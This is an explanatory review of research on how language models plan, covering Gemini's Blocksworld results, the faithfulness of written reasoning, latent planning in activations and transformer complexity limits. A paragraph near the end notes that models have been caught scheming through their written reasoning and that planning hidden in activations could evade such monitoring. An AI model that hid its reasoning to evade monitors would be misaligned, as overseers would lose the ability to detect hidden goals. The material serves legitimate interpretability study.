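When no two targets share a tower, a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. If $T$ is the set of targets and $\mathrm{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of target $b$, then

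$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2 \cdot \mathrm{depth}(b) + 2(|T| - 1).$$

Each covering block takes two actions to remove (unstack it, put it down). Each target except the lowest takes two to place (pick it up, stack it). In the smallest Grand Challenge task, the goal is to have block b3 on block b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan has $14 + 6 + 2 = 22$ steps, and Gemini found one of that length. (The formula gives only even numbers, while the lengths listed for High Towers are all odd. Those plans probably include one more action, to pick up the target.)

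The researchers also rewrote each task as an equivalent puzzle about a graph. The table became a root node, each tower became a chain of nodes, and the hand became a node that could hold one other node at a time. Gemini solved 14 High Towers tasks and 14 Grand Challenge tasks in this form, compared with 13 and 16 in the original. So its success did not depend much on the familiar words, although it often solved different tasks in the two versions.

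In their summary, Bohnet and colleagues write that models follow the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". The results in their appendix, here for the original Blocksworld version, are more mixed:

| Series | Tasks | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 |
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 |
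| Total | 174 | 61 | 43 |

Gemini solved 35% of the tasks and found a shortest plan for 25%. "Near-perfect" applies only to the tasks it solved in two of the four series. One of its valid Harvest plans had 456 steps when 268 would have been enough.

The main text also gives a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest series, but the appendix supports only 33% for Harvest and 36% for Interleaved Harvest. The shares of shortest plans in the main text, 21% and 10%, match the appendix, so the 58% seems to be a mistake or to come from a different count. The researchers deliberately included tasks far too large for the model, so the low rates alone are not damning.

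The comparison with classical planners is weaker than it looks. LAMA had 60 seconds per task, but when Corrêa and colleagues gave it 30 minutes, it solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld tasks. Gemini would have to write almost 400 tokens per second to finish its reasoning for a 500-step plan in 60 seconds. Bohnet and colleagues write that LAMA's plans for Interleaved Harvest were consistently less efficient than Gemini's, but LAMA's plans were shorter with eight towers (84 steps to Gemini's 110) and with ten (106 to 132).

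The tasks also split into easy parts because each tower has only one target, so uncovering one target never gets in the way of another. A model can find a shortest plan without any search by uncovering each target in turn and then stacking them, a procedure the formula nearly spells out. When two targets share a tower, this procedure is no longer enough, and most of Gemini's valid plans were 25 to 35% too long.

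### Forty-seven tokens per step

Bohnet and colleagues found that when Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 tokens per step in all four series, while its failures clustered at high token counts. They infer that Gemini simulates the task one step at a time and fails when the simulation exceeds its token allowance.

Corrêa and colleagues give the allowance of Gemini 3.1 Pro as 65,536 reasoning tokens. At 47 tokens per step, that would be enough for

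$$65{,}536 / 47 \approx 1{,}400 \text{ steps}.$$

This is only a rough estimate, because it combines figures from two studies of different Gemini versions. But it is consistent with the longest plan Gemini found in DeepMind's study, a 1,284-step solution to a graph task, which would take about 60,000 tokens at this rate.

However, most of the failures came too early for the allowance to explain them. The first failure in Grand Challenge was at 502 steps, or about 24,000 tokens, and the first in High Towers was at 301 steps, or about 14,000 tokens. Failures would cluster at high token counts in any case, because small errors accumulate over longer plans. If Gemini got one step in 700 wrong, about half of its 500-step plans would fail. But small errors can't explain every failure either, since Gemini gave a 16-step answer to one task that needed 1,614 steps.

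A steady ratio also doesn't prove that a model adapts its effort to task difficulty. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small transformer on 500,000 mazes with records of A\* search. On new mazes of the same type, the records it wrote were longer when A\* needed more steps. On mazes that differed more from the training data, this relationship disappeared. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids without walls, and on some it wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

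Familiarity can affect larger models in a similar way. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B four-block tasks with 15 sets of disguised names. Successful solutions typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. With one set, made of random strings, the model recognised Blocksworld and needed only about 2,000, although the tasks were just as hard. Gemini's ratio may therefore hold only for tasks as familiar as Blocksworld.

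### Simulation in text or a map in the activations

Bohnet and colleagues propose two explanations for Gemini's results, which could both be true. In the first, Gemini uses its written reasoning as working memory. It finds a target, traces the blocks on top of it one by one, lists them, and then works through the list. In the second, Gemini's activations form a kind of map as it reads the task, in which blocks of the same tower are close together. The model could then find the right tower without following the chain of facts step by step.

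The researchers favour the first explanation because Gemini's reasoning lists the chains, including all seven blocks on top of b3, and because the number of tokens grows in proportion to the plan. But they find it hard to explain how step-by-step simulation alone would pick the right facts out of a shuffled list so efficiently. They can't rule out the map because they studied Gemini through its public interface, without access to its activations. The earlier evidence for such maps comes from models that had learned a graph in training rather than read one in a prompt.

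Neither the steady token count nor the shuffled list does much to show which explanation is right. The token count would probably grow in proportion to the plan's length under either one, because Gemini drafts its plan before answering. The draft in the published example has a numbered line for each action. If a line takes about ten tokens, tracing the blocks, drafting the plan and checking it could easily add up to 47 tokens per step, however the model chose the actions. A shuffled list is not much of an obstacle, because attention lets a transformer look up which block is on b34 without reading the list in order.

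### What Gemini's interface reveals

The published example is only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. According to Google's developer documentation, the interface returns summaries, but the token count covers the full text. The figure of 47 tokens per step is therefore based on the full reasoning, while Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about what Gemini wrote comes from summaries.

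The example also shows that a summary is limited evidence of a model's reasoning. In the last line of the printed draft, the hand puts down b2, although it has just picked up b21. A reader can't tell whether the mistake is in Gemini's reasoning, the summary or the printed version.

Corrêa and colleagues, by contrast, write that Gemini models "expose reasoning tokens", but they used the official interface, so they probably read summaries too. This weakens the best evidence against memorisation, which is Gemini's results in the four disguised domains that were never identified in the text they read, because a summary could easily omit a passing remark that a task looks like a lift problem.

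Other companies besides Google also withhold their models' full reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had 27 models play a board game against each other but could analyse the reasoning of only 14. They left proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 out of the analysis because these return only summaries of their reasoning. Most direct evidence on whether written reasoning can be trusted therefore comes from open models, which are usually weaker.

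### Does the text produce the plan?

Even the full text might not show how a model found its plan. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of robot control, defines reasoning as faithful when the model uses the text to generate its action, rather than producing the two separately. Researchers can test this by changing the text and checking whether the action changes too.

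In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) varied the text used to train small transformers to solve mazes. One model learned from correct records of A\* search, as in earlier work by Lehnert and colleagues. A second learned from records that had been swapped between mazes, so each described a search through the wrong maze. A third learned from paths alone. On new mazes, the first model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, the second 83.3% and the third 10.0%. Training on search records greatly improved accuracy, whether or not they described the right maze.

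The model trained on correct records also often made mistakes in its own. On a second type of maze, a program that checked every line found an error in 19% of the records that came before a correct path. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the path then raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This is a warning about reasoning models, since developers often reward only the final answer.

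The check was strict, since one bad line made a whole record invalid. More importantly, the swapped records show that a model can learn to plan with irrelevant text when its training contains nothing else, but not that models with ordinary training ignore what they write.

There is good evidence that some models do follow their own written reasoning. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave small Qwen models the task of archiving unlocked files and leaving locked ones alone. Sometimes a message announced that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the models had to work this out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% with reasoning.

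Neither meaningless filler of the same length nor an accurate table of the locks gave the same benefit. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the model acted on that reasoning, even though it contradicted the model's own history. In this task, the content of the text clearly affected the action.

A decision can also depend on only part of the written reasoning. Chen and colleagues studied four-in-a-row, in which two players try to line up four pieces on a 4-by-9 board. They turned 9,696 pieces of written reasoning into search trees and tested which parts of the trees predicted the chosen moves. For every model they analysed, a formula that used only the position right after each candidate move predicted the choice better than one that used the whole tree.

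Researchers removed paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose its move again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60% of cases. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in less than 5% of cases. Restoring the paragraphs that looked further ahead made almost no further difference. The models wrote out what their opponent might do several moves later, but mostly did not use it to choose their move.

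The removal test could miss some of the effect of looking ahead, because a paragraph about the immediate move may already contain a verdict that the model reached by considering later moves. But the prediction test supports the same conclusion. The result covers only one game, and the models rarely looked far ahead, averaging less than two moves.

A model can also choose well after describing the situation wrongly. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a game on a 3-by-3 board with two X's, one O and six empty squares. The model wrote that the board had two O's and one empty square, then made an optimal move. The move could have been luck on such a small board, but the written description can't have been the reason for it.

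A model's activations can reveal its answer before its written reasoning does, and the size of this gap seems to depend heavily on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that try to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it is still reasoning. The probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before its text revealed one on questions that mainly test knowledge, but on graduate-level science questions the answer became readable in the activations and in the text at about the same rate. Stopping the reasoning as soon as a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

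These were multiple-choice questions, not planning tasks. In a related study of actions, *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they altered the activations to reverse the decision, the model often wrote a justification for the new choice.

Large Blocksworld tasks are probably closer to the harder questions, because the model has to trace long chains of facts before it knows which blocks to move. Gemini therefore probably uses its written reasoning to solve them, but the text could still leave out some of the reasoning. In experiments by Kharlapenko and colleagues, where other words replaced the names of actions, QwQ-32B's activations for a renamed action gradually changed as it reasoned. After about 7,000 tokens, the activations for "pick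 up" were similar whichever word stood for it.

The researchers then took these later activations from solved tasks and inserted them early in the reasoning on new tasks. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points in the best cases, and by less on average. Part of the benefit of long reasoning therefore came from changes inside the model that were not visible in the text.

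## Planning hidden in a model's activations

A model can also plan without writing its plan down. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the next word. A model that reliably gets such articles right probably represents that word before it writes the article. In latent planning, the model represents a future word or goal in its activations, and this representation causes both the word and the text that leads up to it.

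### Reading activations

Researchers can search a model's activations for a future word with a probe, like those that predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers. They run the model on many prompts, save its activations at one position and train the probe to predict from them which word the model writes later. If the probe can predict the later word for new prompts, the activations contain information about that word.

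But this doesn't prove that the model planned the word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could learn to predict from the activations at 6 that three numbers later the model will write 12, by doing the arithmetic itself. The model only has to add 2 to the last number each time, so it may not represent 12 until it gets there.

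In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) use the weaker standard, counting it as planning if information about upcoming text is readable before the model writes it. In Llama 3.2 3B, the activations at a paragraph break revealed about as much about the next paragraph as that paragraph's first five tokens would. In Gemma-2-9B, the next topic became readable mainly at the break, so the model seemed to do little to prepare it while writing the previous paragraph.

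### Changing activations

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and check whether the later text changes. In an example from *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), a poem's first line ended in "fright", which the model would normally rhyme with a word like "night". When the researchers inserted activations from a line ending in "fear", the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear".

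Hanna and Ameisen used patching to check a probe. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, a probe could predict the animal quite well before the model had written anything, with a score between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1. The researchers then replaced all the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a story that had led to a different animal. If the model had already chosen an animal there, the other story's animal should now have appeared. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model they patched, and usually the animal did not change. The words before the animal also did little to narrow the choice, as when one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", a description that fits many animals.

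Steering is a related method. Instead of copying an activation from one run, researchers add a vector, usually the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", for example, they would add

$$v = m\,(\bar h_{\text{pain}} - \bar h_{\text{sick}}),$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average activation at the same position in lines with that rhyme, and $m$ sets the strength.

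### Tracing a circuit

Patching and steering show that an activation matters, but not how the model gets from there to its output. The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder makes them easier to read. It is a second network, trained to imitate one feedforward step of the model. If $h$ is the input to that step, the transcoder computes

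$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\tilde h'$ should be close to the step's real output. The list $z$ is very long (163,840 numbers in the transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models), but training keeps almost all of it at zero for any given text. Each number in the list is called a feature, and ideally it responds to a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

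A feature circuit is a diagram of how features affect each other and the output. Each arrow shows how much one feature directly raises another. To compute these effects exactly, researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so the diagram doesn't explain why the model attended to one earlier word rather than another. Because the diagram describes the imitation rather than the original model, researchers test a circuit by switching features off or strengthening them in the original.

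### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to write that word later than the next token, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write text that suits the word, which they call backward planning because the model works back from its goal.

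The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why the definition needs its second condition. The model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was called. The representation affects the answer without affecting the words before it, so this isn't planning under the definition.

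### The rabbit experiment

Anthropic produced the first causal evidence of latent planning in a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also fed into features that promote comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line could become "His hunger was a powerful habit". The model had changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, so the result meets both conditions.

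Changing these features had an effect only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" there, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One poem about a silver moon ended with "a lone white rabbit". The insertions show that Haiku can write towards a word whose features are inserted, but they are weaker evidence that it usually picks a word in advance. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

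A different method has since given a similar result. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a description in words, and the description back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the description at the line break mentioned an intention to end the next line with "rabbit". When researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and steered Claude with the difference between the activations made from the two versions, the line ended in "mouse" about half the time.

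### "An accountant" in Qwen-3

Anthropic's evidence came from a closed model, so outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment. Hanna and Ameisen studied open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their main test had 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, each calling for a particular noun. The correct article before the noun was "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without planning, so the "an" cases are the informative ones.

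The two smallest models always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14-billion model got more than 80%. For "Someone who handles financial records is", its circuit has four main stages:

1. The description activates features for accounting and "accountant".
2. These activate features that promote words beginning with "acc".
3. They also activate features that promote "an".
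4. The model writes "an", and "accountant" can follow.

To test this, the researchers set a model's planning features to zero in cases it had answered correctly, which made it less likely to write "an". They then raised the features to five times their normal strength in cases it had got wrong, which made "an" much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the planning features had much effect when the correct article was "a", probably because the model writes "a" by default.

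The planning features, such as "accountant", worked largely through other features, such as the ones that promote "an". When the researchers changed the planning features and froze all the others, the effect was much weaker, and boosting the planning features hurt as often as it helped. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly because the two words often appear together.

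"An accountant" could also act as a single unit in the model, like one long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this with a second test, in which some animals leave and the model has to write "there is 1" or "there are 2". The words "is 1" are much less likely to be a single unit, and the researchers still found similar planning features. The smallest models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog", while the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters always chose the right verb. In a third test, which required the Spanish article "el" or "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few planning features.

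Model size seems to have affected how often planning features appeared. The smallest models seldom had any active. The middle-sized models had far fewer active when they failed on "an" than when they succeeded, and boosting the features they did have improved their answers, so they seem to have had the beginnings of the mechanism that worked reliably in the 14-billion-parameter model.

This is planning over a very short distance, since the planned word comes immediately after the word it affects. In Blocksworld, the right first action may depend on a goal dozens of steps away.

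### How far ahead models plan a rhyme

To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme. Its circuits suggest that it usually starts the second line without much planning. Near the end of the line, features that track its length become active, and the model attends to the first line to find the rhyming sound.

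The researchers then suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and inserted those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers gave each model its original second line and the one it had written under steering, both without the last word. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from that line than from the original. It reached the rhyme about equally often from both, although the larger models showed a slight trend in the expected direction.

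Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, came to a more positive conclusion. They steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found evidence of planning in all of them, although it was weaker in the smaller ones. To test for backward planning, they removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model write that word again. For example, one first line ended in "brick", and the second was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The model was then given only "And stood for years, enduring every", so nothing in the prompt required a rhyme with "brick". Models still produced words with the original rhyme more often than chance, and steering towards a new rhyme made the rewritten words follow that one instead.

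Both results are consistent with models that plan a few words ahead but rarely a whole line. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steering was still pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could have hidden a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording could point to the rhyme, but a model that prepares only the last few words would still pass their test. In one example from Gemma2 9B, the line began "Soaring above" with or without steering, and steering changed only the rest, from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". The parts of the model that carried the rhyme mattered mostly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found features that prepared short phrases, such as one that promoted "night" before the model wrote "in the night", though only in a small minority of couplets.

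Maar and colleagues also tested questions whose answers need "a" or "an". In all 23 models, steering at the end of the question towards a different answer also changed the article. This suggests that even models with about a billion parameters can do some of what Hanna and Ameisen saw only in larger ones. It doesn't show that the small models use this ability reliably without steering.

### Information that models store but don't use

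A model can rhyme by looking back at the first line when it needs a rhyme, or it can store the rhyme at the line break and use it from there, as Haiku seemed to. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families to see which method they use.

The researchers first trained probes to predict the second line's rhyming word. In the largest model of each family, the word was much easier to predict at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. As a check, the researchers also trained probes on ordinary text, where predicting eight tokens ahead worked no better than using word frequency alone. The information at the line break therefore seems to be specific to the rhyming task.

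They then replaced the activations at all layers, at either the first line's last word or the line break, with those from a line that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

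Only Gemma-3-27B used the information about the rhyme that it had stored at the line break. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also had this information there, but replacing it made almost no difference. If Ma and Rui had used only probes, all three models would have appeared to plan ahead.

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing a single layer at the line break redirected up to 63% of the rhymes. Around layer 30 of 62, the main influence on the rhyme shifted from the last word to the line break. The researchers traced this shift to five attention heads, parallel parts of an attention step, which carried the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing only the information that took this route redirected 57% of the rhymes, about 90% of the single-layer effect. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

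These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 attempts each, and the 63% has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. Gemma-3-27B may also not be unique, because Maar and colleagues could steer both it and Gemma2 9B strongly at the line break, and Ma and Rui tested no Gemma 2 models.

The patching test also covers only forward planning, since it measures the final rhyme and not the words before it. Maar and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-27B also changed those earlier words in a way that made the new rhyme more likely. Together, the two studies make Gemma-3-27B probably the best-supported case of latent planning in an open model. But it may store only the sound of the rhyme, while Haiku had features for particular words.

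### A model that improvises

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for an early feature representing "habit" that, when suppressed, would change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove "habit" from the line, but they found none. The features for "habit" had an effect only when the model reached the last word, where cues about sound and about giving in to an urge combined to produce it.

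The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. It wrote a comma after the name of the list and the 1 eight tokens later. A feature that promotes "1" was already active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. The feature might represent the phrase "second element" in the instructions rather than a planned token, but it did affect the code before the 1.

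Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvising across 60 programming tasks it could solve, sometimes from one token to the next. The researchers left some cases undecided, such as when the supposedly planned word was already in the prompt. A good rhyme or a working program therefore isn't enough to tell whether the model planned or improvised.

### How the task affects the horizon, and whether models consider alternatives

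Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how far ahead a model's activations carry information in different tasks. They compressed the activations before the answer into a short code $A$, and those behind each later token into a code $B$. They then calculated the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

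$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The researchers trained small transformers, about the size of the smallest GPT-3 model, on two artificial tasks. When a model had to continue sentences from an invented grammar, the information in its activations about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. When a model had to find a route through a graph, the information about later steps stayed high. On short routes, the activations before the answer contained more information about the second intermediate node than the first, which might mean that the model worked backward from the goal.

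Each graph had two correct routes and a decoy. On short routes, the model's activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it did not take as about the decoy. On long routes, the ratio was 1.45. The model therefore seems to keep some record of the alternatives, as a search program would.

However, the researchers didn't change any activations, so they can't tell whether the model used this information to choose. The prompt also describes every connection in the graph, and the activations may just preserve some of that description. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, had a related problem when trying to read unchosen routes from a model's activations. In one experiment, a probe that could identify the chosen option could work out the unchosen one by elimination. Sion then built pairs of tasks with the same choice and the same representations of the options, but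 with a different unchosen option leading onwards. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Sion points out that this shows only that the probe could not find the alternatives, not that the model ignored them.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The evidence for longer look-ahead is stronger in chess. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with tree search, but the network can also pick a move without searching. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested the network alone on tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. They found that it represents future moves of the correct solution. Patching the activations for a single square had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move when a future move would end on that square.

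Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network does consider alternatives and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies a lot between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, because preferences learned in training can override it.

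Leela shows that a neural network can learn to look ahead internally, without writing anything down, even when its developers did not train it specifically to do so. But Leela plays chess, which rewards looking ahead more than most text does, so the result does not show that language models look ahead to the same extent.

### What researchers still can't see

None of these studies of language models traced a plan for a standard planning task such as Blocksworld. The best causal evidence concerns articles, verbs, rhymes and short programs, where the planned word is usually only a few tokens away. Evidence that a model chooses a rhyme in advance does not show that it can keep track of twenty blocks.

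Researchers group and label many features by hand, so a circuit partly reflects their judgement about what each feature means. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small part of what the model did.

The results may also understate how much newer models plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing does little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct "an" whatever the model predicted. They also suggest that reinforcement learning could encourage planning, but no one seems to have tested this with feature circuits in a large reasoning model.

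There also appears to be no published study of latent planning in Gemini itself. Outsiders can't access its activations, so they can't check whether it forms the internal map of block towers that Bohnet and colleagues proposed. The nearest evidence comes from Gemma, Google's family of open models, for which Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* provides ready-made transcoders. But Gemma-2-2B improvised the carrot couplet while Gemma-3-27B stored its rhymes in advance, so results from one Gemma model may not hold for another, let alone for Gemini.

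Outsiders can still measure how much a closed model can do without writing anything down. Nanda, who also worked on the study by Maar and colleagues, reports on LessWrong that OpenAI's Astra can do 7.2 arithmetic steps in a row in a single forward pass, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 can each do 4.1. These figures give some idea of how much reasoning a model can do without showing it in its text, although arithmetic is not planning.

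Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to notice that it is pursuing a hidden goal, and researchers have caught models scheming in experiments this way. A model that could plan well in its activations might avoid such detection. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3, so their results are not alarming in themselves, but the ability grew with model size. Monitoring planning in activations directly is still difficult because finding feature circuits requires transcoders, and few exist for large open models.

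## How much computation planning needs and what a transformer can supply

A model that plans only in its activations has to do all its planning within single passes, each with a fixed number of layers. Researchers can use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need, to work out some of what a pass can compute, even for closed models such as Gemini.

### Four classes of problem

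Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem, such as time or memory, grow with the size of the input. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than a fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. The table lists four classes of yes-or-no problems, such as whether a given task has a plan. Each class contains the ones above it.

| Class | What it takes to solve the problems |
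|---|---|
| TC⁰ | A circuit with polynomially many gates, whose depth stays the same however large the input |
| P | Polynomial time |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution, though finding one may take longer |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time |

A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same level work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. In TC⁰, a gate can take any number of inputs and test, for instance, whether most of them are 1.

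A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a program can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. Complete problems are therefore the hardest in their class. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP.

### Planning is PSPACE-complete

Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) outlines the two parts of his proof. The first part uses divide and conquer to show that polynomial memory is enough. With $n$ facts there are at most $2^n$ states, so a plan never needs more than $2^n - 1$ steps, because a longer one would visit some state twice. To check whether $2^k$ steps are enough to get from one state to another, a program tries every state as a halfway point and runs the same check on each half, with $2^{k-1}$ steps.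 It can reuse the first half's memory for the second, so it stores only one halfway state for each of about $n$ levels of recursion, or roughly $n^2$ facts in all, although the search may take an enormous amount of time.

The second half translates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, into a planning task. Facts record the symbol in each cell of the tape and the machine's position, and each rule of the machine becomes an action. A plan exists exactly when the machine would output yes. A planner that was fast on every task could therefore also be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

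Planning can be hard even when each action is simple. The 2026 paper shows that the problem stays PSPACE-complete when every action has one effect and at most two preconditions. Picking up a block in Blocksworld is more complex than that, with three preconditions and four effects. Specifying the goal completely doesn't help either, according to *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014).

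A binary counter shows how long a plan can get. It has $n$ bits, all 0 at the start, and the goal is to have all of them at 1. Action $i$ sets bit $i$ to 1 and all lower bits to 0, and it is possible only when bit $i$ is 0 and all lower bits are 1. With three bits, the states are

$$000 \to 001 \to 010 \to 011 \to 100 \to 101 \to 110 \to 111.$$

Every state before the goal allows exactly one action, so the only plan for $n$ bits has $2^n - 1$ steps. With 40 bits, the task has only 40 distinct actions, but the plan has about 1.1 trillion steps. At Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 47 reasoning tokens per step, a model would need about 52 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

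The counter's plan is long but not difficult to find, since the planner never has to choose between actions. It also isn't the kind of plan people usually want. If only plans of polynomial length count, deciding whether one exists is in NP, because a verifier can check such a plan quickly. NP is therefore the more relevant class for most practical planning.

### What one pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. A few levels of gates can reproduce each layer, and the number of layers is fixed, so the circuit's depth doesn't depend on the input. The proof allows each number inside the model about $\log n$ bits for an input of $n$ tokens. Real models use a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32.

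Therefore no transformer, whatever its size, can correctly decide in one pass, for every possible planning task, whether a plan exists. Problems in TC⁰ need only logarithmic memory, and computer scientists have known since the 1960s that some problems need more than that but can be solved with polynomial memory. The hardest problems in PSPACE, including planning, must be among them.

The theorem applies only to inputs above some unspecified size, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers may solve small cases easily. Companies can train transformers on a massive scale because they are easy to run in parallel, which also keeps them shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as easy to run in parallel would have similar limits.

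Checking a plan does fit into TC⁰. A precondition holds at a given step if the last earlier action that changed the fact made it true or, if no action changed it, if it was true in the starting state. A circuit can check every precondition this way at once. A single pass could therefore in principle verify a long plan that it could never have found, though training isn't guaranteed to produce a model that does so.

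Tracking changes is harder when each one depends on the one before. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by repeatedly swapping the cups in two positions, and the model has to name the final order. The last swap doesn't reveal where any particular cup started. Computer scientists widely conjecture that such problems lie outside TC⁰.

### What written reasoning adds

With written reasoning, the model can record the order of the cups after each swap, so each pass has to handle only one swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a transformer with $T$ reasoning tokens can compute anything a circuit with $T$ gates can, whatever the circuit's depth.

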